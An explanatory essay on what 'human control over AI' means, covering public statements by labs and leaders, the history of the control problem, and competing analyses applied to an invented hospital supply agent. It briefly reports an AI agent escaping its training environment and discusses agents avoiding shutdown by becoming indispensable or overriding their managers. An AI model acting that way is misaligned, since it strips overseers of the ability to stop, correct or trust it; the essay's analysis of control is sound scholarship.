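# Human control over AI: what it consists of, and whether it is a sound idea

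## What is meant by human control over AI

Human control over artificial intelligence is the idea that people should be able to decide what AI systems do, and to stop or change them when they want to. Governments and AI companies say they want it, and engineers and philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s. Few of them say what control consists of, and fewer say which people should have it or exactly what they should control.

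### The phrase in public use

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the two men who run it. They write that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future", and they speak of "humanity's control over its own future". This is control over the future, which is much broader than control over an AI system, and apparently everyone is meant to have it. They would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender that control, and they want the leading labs to agree on limits to how capable it becomes. But they do not say who would check that labs keep to the limits, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They come closest to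 naming an ability that control requires when they say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but monitoring, though important, is not enough to give people control.

OpenAI has also used the phrase in other senses. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to stay "subject to human control", which means control over the systems rather than over the future. In August 2026 Altman told a podcaster that the right approach was for people "to deeply control the future". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he feared that a handful of companies or individuals would end up controlling the technology.

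Xi Jinping's wording has also changed. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he spoke of a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", in the English version printed in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Eight weeks later, in Shenzhen, he wanted China and the United States to ensure that "AI always remains under human control", according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The difference may come only from translation and paraphrase, but the two versions would require different institutions. A government can control development through permits and budgets even if nobody can interrupt a system once it is running. Control of AI itself would seem to need someone who can interrupt it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety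 cooperation* (2026) reported that Donald Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, so it is not clear that any idea of human control the two presidents shared included control by regulators.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of those talks on television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" within one sentence, and he did not say who decides which actions are major. The word "involved" weakens the commitment further, because it could describe an officer who receives a notification, an officer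 with ten seconds to object, or the commander who picked the target. Taken literally, Bessent's first version also means that the AI makes the decisions. Xinhua's report of the meeting had one sentence on AI and did not mention military decisions.

Vague language about human control can be used in good faith. Diplomats choose vague words because both sides can accept them, and a company essay doesn't have to be as precise as a contract. The vagueness becomes a problem when a reader takes "under human control" to describe a specific arrangement and tries to find out whether it exists.

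### From Turing to the "control problem"

The worry that machines might escape human control is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing considered what would happen if machines came to think better than people. He thought that even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same time, he predicted that thinking machines would quickly outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which deals with the dominance of machines over people.

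Turing did not say what the machines would take control of, and historians disagree about how seriously he meant the prediction. Some think he was joking, and on one reading he was teasing the intellectuals of his day, who stood to lose status. He was already discussing the off switch in 1951, but he evidently did not think that having one settled the question of control.

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), was more exact about what could go wrong. He set out his case in *Science*, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He distinguished the industrial machines of Butler's time from those of his own, which he thought had become very effective and even dangerous, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). The new machines could learn, and might develop strategies "at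 rates that baffle their programmers", in the words of the article's subheading.

Wiener's illustration was the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop. In the best-known passage of his paper, Wiener draws the general lesson that if people use a machine they "cannot efficiently interfere" with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably for them to get the information they would need in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People can correct a badly worded order if they can step in partway, but otherwise they have to get everything right before the start, and Wiener doubted that they were good at that.

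Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. If Samuel was right, a machine could not compete with its programmer for control, because only the programmer had intentions. But Wiener's argument can hold even if machines have no will. The broom can flood the house simply because it has been given an order that nobody present knows how to countermand. Samuel's idea of intentions "specified in advance" also fits present systems badly, because developers train a model on examples and feedback and then have to test it to find out what it does.

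Two books did most to popularise the modern name for this, the "control problem". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both limiting what a very capable system can do and giving it aims that people could accept. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell emphasised aims. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the central challenge in Russell's book as aligning the machine's objectives with human values, and the problem of control as the difficulty of getting very capable systems to act reliably on human intentions. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and found that his food did too. The example makes the same point about purposes as Wiener did. It also stretches the word "control" well beyond Turing's power switch, since a machine with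 the right aims might satisfy Russell's demand even when nobody could switch it off.

### Who controls what, in which respect, and by what means

A claim about control can be checked when it states who controls what, in what respect, and by what means. The controller is a named person, organisation or group. "Humanity" qualifies only if the claim specifies the body through which it acts. The thing controlled may be a single running system, a model with thousands of running copies, a company's research programme or a whole industry. The respect is what the controller can decide about it, such as whether it runs at all, what it is for, or who may use it. The means is the action the controller would take, such as pressing a switch, refusing a licence, cutting a budget or rewriting an instruction.

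Suppose a passenger takes a taxi in a city she does not know. The driver will stop if she tells him to, but she cannot choose the route, because she does not know the streets and could not tell a detour from a short cut. The question of whether she controls the taxi is too vague to answer, because several people each control something different. She controls whether the ride continues, the driver controls the route, the taxi firm controls which driver is sent, and the city controls, through its licences, whether there are taxis at all. The statement that the taxi is under human control would be true whichever of them it referred to, and it would still be true if the driver took a needless detour and charged her for it.

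The passenger's power to stop the car also depends on where it is, since stopping is easier on a side street than in the middle of a motorway bridge. If the firm replaces the driver with software, she loses very little of that power as long as the car still stops when she asks. The larger change is that the route is no longer chosen by a driver she could argue with, but by a company she cannot see and a program that the company may not fully understand. Asking only whether a human can still stop the car would miss this change.

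The public statement "AI always remains under human control" could mean that a ministry can control which models companies release by refusing permits. It could also mean that a technician can control whether one system in one building keeps running by cutting its power. The wording allows both readings, and a country could have either arrangement without the other.

Compare something OpenAI reports having done. In September 2026, by Constantin's account, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was training. Here all four parts are in place. OpenAI controlled its own training and testing, in respect of whether they went on, by halting them. It is a modest claim beside "control of the future", but one can ask how quickly the company acted, whether it could do so again, and what it gave up. (It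 speaks of "a real competitive cost".)

### The basic terms

The pause is an example of *stopping power*, the ability to halt or refuse permission for a system, a training run or a whole line of development. A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, so people can use stopping power before a finished system exists. *Shaping power* is the ability to decide what a system is for, how capable it is and how it changes. The passenger has stopping power over her ride but almost no shaping power. A regulator that can ban a model but has no say in how a company trains the next one is in a similar position.

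*Oversight* means watching and reviewing what a system does, with or without the power to change it. The passenger who follows the car on her phone's map is exercising oversight, and would be even if the doors were locked. Oversight can still be valuable, because the power to stop a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it. But a promise that humans will "oversee" or "monitor" AI covers only the information they will have, not what they can do with it. "AI control" is also the name of a separate technical research programme on ways to keep models from causing harm even if the models are working against their developers.

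The remaining two terms describe the AI system rather than the person in charge of it. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what some person or group wants. A system can be aligned with one person and not another, as when a driver takes the long way round because his employer wants him to, though his passenger does not. *Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to accept correction and shutdown without working against them. A corrigible driver pulls over when his passenger asks, even if he thinks she is making a mistake.

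A system can be aligned without being corrigible, or the reverse, though the two properties are easily confused. A driver who is sure his passenger is having a heart attack might refuse to stop before the hospital. He may want just what she would want on reflection, which makes him well aligned, but she cannot stop him during the drive. Another driver might care nothing for her and still stop as soon as she spoke. People may get what they want from an aligned system without having to intervene, while a corrigible system lets them intervene when they are not getting it. Which of the two a developer should prefer depends largely on how far anyone can verify a system's aims, and people disagree about that.

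OpenAI's wording separates alignment from control. *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". The November essay goes further, saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That claim would sound odd in Russell's usage, since for him alignment is most of what control requires. It makes good sense on the four-part form, because a system might do everything people wanted while no person could any longer name a respect in which they controlled it, or a means by which they would.

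### Control of a system and control of one's own affairs

In this debate, "control" can also mean either control over an AI system, which is the ability to settle what it does in some respect, or control over one's own affairs, which is the ability to decide what one wants from life and have a fair chance of getting it. Chin and colleagues find that writers on "loss of control" mostly mean control over the system, which is lost when human oversight fails to constrain it, or when it operates outside human control or actively undermines that control. In the end, people more often care about control over their own affairs, such as having a reliable supply of food or work that is worth doing. Writers tend to assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of these things, but it is not always clear how.

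Each kind of control can exist without the other. Most people have no control over the electricity grid but can still rely on having light. Chin and colleagues describe a farmer who controls his fields and brings in a great harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook. People can also lose control without a machine gaining it. An error-prone system far short of superintelligence could disrupt a food supply chain badly enough to leave people unable to get dinner. The general term for people losing the ability to influence what matters to them is *disempowerment*.

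Some critics reply that people cannot lose control because they never had it. They have a point about control of the future, which nobody has yet had, although the word "remain" in the title of OpenAI's essay implies otherwise. The reply is much weaker against narrower claims. A company that could pause its training run in September but not a year later would have lost a specific form of control.

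Control also comes at different levels, as Chin and colleagues stress, and a person can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. A taxi passenger who gives up choosing the route may still choose the destination, and whether to take a taxi at all. But people can also lose control at the higher levels while every AI system remains under human control. A government could keep the power to shut down every data centre on its territory while its citizens had less and less say over their jobs, prices and news.

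## What a controller must be able to do

Writers who warn about losing control of AI rarely explain what control would be. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about AI companies handing their own research over to AI agents, defines a loss-of-control incident as a scenario in which humans "no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts", temporarily or permanently. This definition doesn't say what having control means. Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to explain it better, but their analyses disagree. The easiest way to see how far they disagree is to apply them all to one system.

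### A hospital's supply agent

A hospital hands its ordering over to an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. The agent orders dressings, saline and drugs, moves stock between wards and pays the suppliers. The supply manager instructed it to keep every ward stocked at a reasonable cost. It does this well, and in two years no ward has run out of anything important. But nobody at the hospital can explain why it orders what it does on a given morning, and the firm that sold it can explain only a little more. The manager sees each order after the agent has placed it. She has a switch that stops the agent within a minute, and the agent does nothing to prevent her from using it.

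This invented case is deliberately ordinary. The agent is neither hostile nor superintelligent, and the switch works, so any differences between the analyses don't come from different views about how dangerous future systems will be.

### Abilities over the system

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that control comes in degrees. It can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the wheel has more direct control than a passenger who has to ask a chauffeur. It can also be more or less robust, depending on how many different circumstances it would survive. A skilled driver keeps control of a car in the rain or when tired, while a poor one may manage only when rested and on a dry road. Control also has at least five dimensions: whether the thing does what the controller wants, whether the controller understands it, whether they can monitor it, whether and how precisely they can intervene, and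 whether they can change or stop it.

If Nyholm is right, there is no single answer to whether the manager controls the agent. She does very well at stopping it and well at getting what she wants from it. She can monitor it, but only after the event. She can intervene by rewriting its instructions, but not precisely, because she can't predict what a new wording will do. She understands it poorly. Nobody knows how robust her control is, because the two years have been quiet, with no epidemic or supplier bankruptcy. Nyholm adds that different people may have different dimensions of control, so the vendor may have some of the understanding while the manager can switch the agent off.

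Someone who had all five, fully and robustly, would have as much control as possible. Such cases exist, though they are not very interesting. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a tic-tac-toe program that does not learn. People can check its source code line by line, and the paper calls it fully controllable, explainable and safe.

Anthony Aguirre has set a stricter test. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) asked that people be centrally involved and that there be guaranteed limits on what a system does by itself. In a later paper, he says people must be able to comprehend the system, modify its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

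Aguirre's list resembles Nyholm's but differs in two important ways. First, Nyholm counts a system's doing what its owner wishes as part of control. Aguirre leaves that out to keep control separate from alignment, so the hospital's two years of full shelves don't count on his test. Second, Nyholm's dimensions are matters of degree, while Aguirre requires all five of his properties, so a hospital with only four lacks meaningful control. The supply agent fails on comprehensibility, whatever else the manager can do, and may also fail on boundaries unless someone has capped its spending. But Aguirre drew up the list with superintelligence in mind, and argues that people could not satisfy it there. The test may be too strict for a system that only orders hospital supplies.

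*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) leads to the opposite conclusion. It distinguishes three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying to the system what it should do. Control is the ability "to retain or regain control of a situation", especially when the other two have failed. This definition is circular, but the example makes it usable: unplugging the system is a channel that overrides instructions sent by any other route. The manager has such a channel, so on this account she is in control. She doesn't need to understand the agent, because control is meant for situations where understanding fails.

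A cyclist can brake without knowing how a bicycle stays upright, but a manager who doesn't understand the agent may not know when to use the switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position that seems reasonable. People who are to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping the activity. The manager could have that much information without understanding the agent. If someone counts the boxes in the storeroom every evening, she will know that the insulin is running low, even if she never finds out why the agent let that happen. The count would not help her with mistakes that don't show up in the storeroom until it is too late, such as a contract that commits the hospital to a supplier about to fail.

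The same work notes that an organisation may keep the authority to switch a system off "but lack an acceptable way to continue essential services afterward". This could happen at this hospital. If the clerks who knew the suppliers have left, the manager may not dare to switch the system off, even though the switch still works. An agent could even cause this while obeying every order, since, as *Human Control* (2023) points out, it can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

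### How a system takes an order

The manager's orders so far have been simple, and it has been clear what would count as obeying them. Yampolskiy analyzes orders for which this is unclear. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!", and distinguishes four types of control by what the car does next. Under explicit control it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control it has already stopped at the gym, without waiting for a command, because it believes a workout would do her good.

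The machine makes more of the decisions as control moves from explicit to delegated. Yampolskiy concludes that none of these types of control keeps people both safe and in charge. Literal obedience is dangerous because people give foolish, contradictory and malicious orders. A machine that decides for itself may keep people safe, but they no longer control it.

This seems too pessimistic for the car. If a passenger says "stop" and the car pulls safely onto the shoulder half a minute later, most people would say she had both control and safety. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that he is not much concerned with cars. He says he is analysing the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that safety cannot be partial where human existence is at stake. He also accepts that some types of control may be possible in some situations. The four types are therefore more useful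 than the dilemma he builds on them, at least for systems like the supply agent.

Suppose the manager reads that a batch of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, may be contaminated, and types "stop ordering heparin". Under explicit control, the agent cancels all heparin orders, and the heart ward runs out on Thursday. Under implicit control, it makes sure the ward has a reserve, then stops ordering. Under aligned control, it guesses that she is worried about one manufacturer and switches to another. Under delegated control, it had already switched manufacturers the week before, when she hadn't yet heard the news.

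The supply agent is normally under delegated control, because it places orders that nobody has asked for. Its switch is a case of explicit control, because the agent stops when the manager presses it, whatever it was doing. One system can evidently be under different types of control at once, depending on the command. Yampolskiy's types also leave out whether the person giving the command can check the result. If the agent changes manufacturer without telling the manager, she needs to know whether it guessed her reason correctly, and with heparin she would probably want to know before the first patient gets it.

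### Whose reasons, and whose understanding

In debates on autonomous weapons, people usually argue for human control on grounds of responsibility. If a machine kills the wrong person, someone should be answerable, and nobody can fairly be answerable for what they could not control. Article 36, a non-profit group that works on weapons, proposed the standard of *meaningful human control*, which requires human involvement to be more than a formality. A person who presses a fire button because a computer signals that it is time, without being clearly aware of what is going on, does not meet this standard.

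Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential philosophical analysis of "meaningful human control" in 2018. They set two necessary conditions for it, *tracking* and *tracing*.

A system satisfies the tracking condition if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and involves a pair of conditionals. For the supply agent, these are roughly that it would order insulin if a ward needed it, and would not order it if the ward didn't. Both conditionals have to hold over a good range of situations, including ones that have never come up.

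That requires more than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It did so by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The supply agent may rely on a similarly accidental pattern. Perhaps it orders by the calendar and buys less in August because the surgeons are on holiday, in which case the hospital could run short if an epidemic came in August. Two years of full shelves cannot rule this out, and neither can inspecting the agent, because nobody understands how it works.

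The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. This person could be an engineer at the vendor rather than the manager. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons example, the programmers know the machine's limits but think that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Neither group satisfies the condition, because each has only part of the understanding it requires. The same could happen at the hospital, where the vendor might know that the agent has never handled an epidemic while the manager knows that she will get the blame.

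On this account, an off switch has no special importance. A person doesn't have to approve each action shortly before it happens, though some critics of autonomous weapons demand this. A system can also do wrong while under meaningful human control. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has the required control, which is a good part of why she is to blame.

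However, the word "reasons" is ambiguous. A critic of the account has pointed out that it may refer to a person's motives or to the facts that really count for or against an action, and these differ when the person is mistaken. Suppose the manager wants to stop stocking a drug because she wrongly believes that its replacement has arrived. An agent that tracked her motives would let the shelf go empty, while one that tracked the facts would keep ordering the drug against her wishes. The critic argues that the theory needs the second meaning, since it borrows from accounts of responsibility on which an addict lacks control because he cannot act on the good reasons he has. That may be right about responsibility, but an agent that overrules its manager, even correctly, does not seem to be under her control.

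### Control of the supplies

Chin and colleagues define a person or organisation as being in control if it can choose realistic goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals would not have come about by themselves. Someone who sets out to travel faster than light is not in control, because the goal is impossible. Someone who tries to win the lottery honestly might succeed, but could not do so reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

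They call whoever sets a goal the entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it the system. Here the hospital is the entity, and its system includes the storeroom, the suppliers and the porters as well as the agent. So the hospital controls its supplies if the shelves are reliably full and it can still decide what should be on them. They treat whether anybody controls the agent as a separate question.

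They think an entity is in control only if it can set and reset goals, has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, has requisite variety (enough different responses to match the situations it faces), and has parts whose goals fit the goals of the whole. The hospital is most likely to fail at resetting goals. After a scare elsewhere, the board might decide that it would rather hold large reserves than save money. If the manager rewrote the instructions and the agent went on saving money, the hospital would have lost control in this sense, even though no ward had run out of anything.

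Whether someone has control also depends on whose goals we consider. A nurse who wants the old brand of needle back but can't get it doesn't control which needles are used, even though the hospital does.

This definition fits what most people care about better than any of the others, but it depends heavily on the word "reliably", which Chin and colleagues leave to context. A small child whose parents give him whatever he asks for can set goals and achieve them, but he may be lucky in his parents rather than in control. Chin and colleagues could answer that he is in control for as long as it lasts, or that he isn't, because his parents might stop. The hospital needs to know which answer applies to it, and to find out it would have to look at what the other analyses emphasise, such as why the agent works and what would happen without it.

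### Preventing mistakes and finding them later

A fuller version of the case would include people other than the manager, who might be someone who set a spending limit before the agent went live, a clerk who checks deliveries at the loading bay, or an auditor who visits once a year. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) sorts such arrangements by when they work and at what level. It defines control as operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either looks at what has already happened or belongs to policy and governance, and it mostly serves to detect failures, correct them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. According to the paper, when oversight does prevent a failure, it does so by triggering a control.

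The spending limit and the switch are therefore controls, and the audit is oversight. The manager's screen is also oversight, unless she can cancel an order before the lorry leaves. This narrow use of "control" excludes governance, so a ministry that refuses a licence for hospital agents would not be controlling them, even though it would have the power to stop them.

The clerk is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, an automated production line with a human quality check at the end. The line and the inspector can be described as two things, in which case the inspector oversees the line, or as a single system, in which case the inspector is part of its controls. The factory is the same under either description, but they say that management has to choose one, and that the choice can affect how the factory is run. At the hospital, a manager who sees the clerk as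 part of the system is more likely to ask what happens when he is ill.

They also suggest measuring how well such supervision works by multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the clerk sees 90 per cent of deliveries, notices half of the mistakes in them, and catches 60 per cent of those early enough to put them right. The hospital then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, or about 27 per cent, of the agent's mistakes. It could truthfully announce that a human checks its deliveries, but few people would guess from this that nearly three-quarters of the mistakes go uncorrected.

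### The verdicts side by side

| Analysis | What it looks for | Verdict on the supply agent | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyholm | Five dimensions, each a matter of degree | Partly under control: strong on stopping, weak on understanding | Learning how it behaves in an emergency |
| Aguirre's five properties | All five at once | Not under meaningful control | People coming to comprehend it, with the other four in place |
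| *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* | A way to regain the situation when understanding and instruction fail | Under control | The switch failing |
| Yampolskiy | What the system makes of a command | Delegated control day to day, explicit control at the switch | Changing how much it decides unasked |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | Not shown to be under meaningful control | Evidence of what it responds to, and one person who understands it and answers for it |
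| Chin and colleagues | Goals that the entity can set and reliably achieve | The hospital controls its supplies | Goals that nobody can reset, or shelves that are no longer reliably full |
| Manheim and Homewood | Operational measures that prevent failures | Some control, some oversight | Drawing the boundary of the system elsewhere |

The case combines three facts: the agent works well, nobody understands it, and the manager can switch it off. The sharpest differences in the table come from how much weight each analysis gives each fact. Chin and colleagues rely mostly on the agent's good results. Aguirre's list and the tracing condition treat the lack of understanding as decisive, while *ARCHES* treats the manager's ability to switch the agent off as decisive.

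If the hospital removed the switch and changed nothing else, it would no longer be in control according to *ARCHES*, but Chin and colleagues could still say that it controlled its supplies. Many people would find the latter conclusion hard to accept and would want to say that the hospital had lost some control when it removed the switch, though they would have to admit that its shelves were as full as before.

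### Does the disagreement make the concept confused?

Careful people who agreed on the facts about an agent that orders bandages still disagreed about whether it was under human control, answering "yes", "no" and "partly". This might suggest that "human control" has no clear meaning. If so, a government that promises to keep AI under human control has promised nothing specific, and nobody could show that it broke the promise.

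Plenty of evidence supports this charge. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms. Some are about people keeping systems under their control. Others are about systems that have good values, or that simply "will not do nasty things", and these definitions could be met even if humans had no power over any machine.

The philosopher Scott Robbins distinguishes three things that "meaningful" could describe in the phrase "meaningful human control." It may describe the human, who must then be qualified for the task. An able adult with no medical training, for example, should not be in charge of a program that reads X-rays. It may describe the control. Tesla tells drivers who use Autopilot to be ready to take over at any moment, but people in that position need about 8 to 15 seconds to grasp what is happening around them, so their nominal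 control is of little use in an emergency. Or it may describe activities that are meaningful in life, such as deciding what is good or beautiful, which Robbins thinks people should keep for themselves.

"Human" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the designer, the operator, the government or the person on the receiving end, like the cyclist who used to catch a driver's eye at a junction and can't do that with a self-driving car. It may even describe a style of control, as when chess commentators call a move "human", and a machine might have that style. "Control", finally, may be over the data that trained the system, its inputs or outputs, the settings in which anyone may use it, or what counts as a good life. Control of training data is easy to overlook and can matter a great deal. One well-regarded skin cancer detector did badly on dark skin, a problem that a doctor operating it could not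 have corrected with a switch. Of the 2,436 training images for which skin colour was recorded, only ten showed darker skin.

Three readings of the first word, five of the second and five of the third make 75 combinations. Many are nonsense, but enough make sense to be a problem. At the hospital, the vendor controls the training data, the hospital's technicians control the inputs, the manager has some control over the outputs, a regulator may control where such agents operate, and the patients control nothing.

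Some social theorists go further than calling the concept of control confused, and deny that control exists in many of the places where people think they have it. Chin and colleagues discuss one version of this view, which holds that nobody can command a complex system, such as a political system, from outside, and that people can only disturb it and adapt to how it works. They reply that the recommended alternatives, such as observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions instead of giving it orders, are very close to what Chin and colleagues call control. They add that without the word we couldn't distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't. This seems right, because a hospital whose agent responds to new instructions is better placed than one whose agent ignores them, whatever we call the difference.

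A concept can have several dimensions without being confused. Canada is larger than India in area but much smaller in population. People who compare the two countries' sizes have to say which they mean, but that does not make size a confused concept. Robbins himself wants those who use the phrase to say which humans should have control, and over what. He does not conclude that they should give it up.

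Put that way, most of the disagreement about the supply agent disappears, because all the writers in the table could accept this description. The manager can stop the agent within a minute but cannot predict its orders. The hospital has reliably got what it wanted for two years, in quiet conditions. Nobody has shown what the agent responds to, and it is unclear whether anyone both understands it and answers for it. Manheim and Homewood propose writing down something close to this. Whoever runs a system would record, for each method of supervision, when it operates, which risks it is meant to reduce, what the humans do, what has to be true for it to work, how it can fail and when someone will review it. A record this specific would be quite difficult to use to disguise poor supervision.

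Naming the dimension of control also blocks a bad argument that uses the word in two senses. Suppose the agent orders the wrong dose of a drug and a patient is harmed. The vendor argues that the hospital had control of the agent because it had the switch, that whoever has control is responsible, and that the hospital is therefore responsible. In the claim about the switch, "control" means being able to stop the agent. But the claim that whoever has control is responsible is plausible only if "control" means something more, such as being able to see the mistake coming. The hospital may still be responsible, perhaps for buying a system that nobody understood, but the vendor would need a different argument to show it.

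The reply still gives no general way to add the dimensions up. Suppose the vendor offers a new version of the agent that explains its orders in plain language but takes an hour to stop. If it stopped as fast as the old one, and nothing else changed, the manager would have more control on any reasonable view. With the slower version, she gains on one dimension and loses on another, and whether she has more control overall depends on how much the hour matters. It hardly matters when the agent only orders dressings, but if the agent also ran the ventilators, the delay would matter more than any explanation it could give. So the claim that one country or company keeps AI under tighter control than another may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, unless the first does at least as well in every respect.

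Naming the dimensions also doesn't settle how much of each is enough. *ARCHES* could agree with Aguirre on every fact about the supply agent and still disagree with him about whether it is acceptable to run the agent with a switch but without understanding it. That disagreement would be about risk, which depends on how bad the agent's mistakes could be, how soon they would show and how well the wards could manage without the agent. A working switch and a nightly count of the storeroom may well be enough for this hospital, but they would not be enough for a weapon or for a system that could anticipate the use of the switch.

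## Feedback, variety and speed as limits on control

The hospital's nightly count and its off switch are of little use without each other. Somebody counts the boxes, decides whether the number is worrying, presses the switch or rewrites an instruction, and counts again the next night to see whether that helped. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. Anyone who controls something by reacting to it depends on a feedback loop, which can be too slow or too coarse for the job even when nobody makes a mistake.

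### The loop in a thermostat

A thermostat can keep a water bath at a target of 37 degrees using a thermometer and a heater. The thermometer measures the water, and the thermostat compares the reading with the target and turns on the heater if the water is too cold. Then the thermometer measures again, and the thermostat turns the heater off once the water is warm enough.

Each step can fail separately. A thermometer next to the heater reads warm while the rest of the bath is cold. If someone has set the target to 73 instead of 37, a thermostat that works perfectly will overheat the bath. The heater may burn out, or be too weak for an unheated shed. Finally, the second measurement may come too late, which causes trouble even when every part is working. If heat takes ten minutes to reach the thermometer, the heater stays on ten minutes too long and the water gets too hot, then cools too far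 before the heater comes on again.

A thermostat also has a limit that no repair can remove. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby pointed out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a water bath's thermostat cannot react to a person approaching with a cold flask, only to the water starting to cool. It gets its information from errors in the temperature, so holding the temperature perfectly constant would cut off the information it needs to keep doing so.

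This kind of regulation depends on small errors that do little harm and give warning of large ones. A slightly dehydrated animal, for example, can drink long before it would die of thirst. When even the first error would be a disaster, the controller has to respond to the threat instead, as a mouse does when it runs for its hole before the cat strikes.

### The loop when a person supervises an agent

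In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine the head of a research group who hands her professional mail over to an AI agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and declines requests that seem unimportant, handling dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, journalists and collaborators, and she owes them different degrees of confidentiality.

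She already has trouble with the first step. If the agent handles forty items an hour and she needs two minutes to check each, an hour of its work takes her eighty minutes to check. So she reads a sample or a daily summary. Chin and colleagues list distortion, coarse detail and late indicators among the ways sensing can fail, and a summary can have all three problems, particularly if the agent writes it.

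Then she has to decide whether something is wrong. A polite refusal to a journalist looks fine unless she remembers what she promised him last year. If she spots the mistake, she may not be able to undo it, because the message has already been sent. If she rewrites the agent's instructions, she has to look for the effect in later messages, where any improvement is mixed with changes she did not intend. Some feedback never arrives, because people who feel snubbed rarely report it.

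*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. The head of the research group is close to that position whenever someone complains about a message she never saw.

### Requisite variety

A supervisor may also have too few actions available. Ashby's law of requisite variety quantifies this limit. Ashby illustrated it with a press photographer, and a version of his example with eight levels of light shows the arithmetic.

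Suppose each level of light is twice as bright as the one below it, and the camera has two settings, wide and narrow. The narrow setting lets in a sixteenth as much light as the wide one, which offsets four levels. If the photographer uses the wide setting for levels 1 to 4 and the narrow setting for levels 5 to 8, he gets exposures 1 to 4 in both cases, so he has reduced eight levels of light to four exposures.

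With two settings and eight levels of light, the photographer will always get at least four different exposures. On either setting, a brighter scene always gives a brighter picture, so each setting can produce a given exposure from only one level of light. Two settings can therefore bring at most two levels to the same exposure. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby usually measured variety in bits, where one bit is one choice between two possibilities. Eight disturbances are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. To get the same exposure every time, the photographer would need eight settings.

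The proof assumes that, under a fixed response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Film that tolerates differences in exposure would violate this assumption. If the prints from exposures 1 and 2 look the same, as do those from 3 and 4 and each following pair, the photographer can reduce the prints to two kinds (3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit). If the prints look the same within each group of four neighbouring exposures, his two settings are enough to make every print alike.

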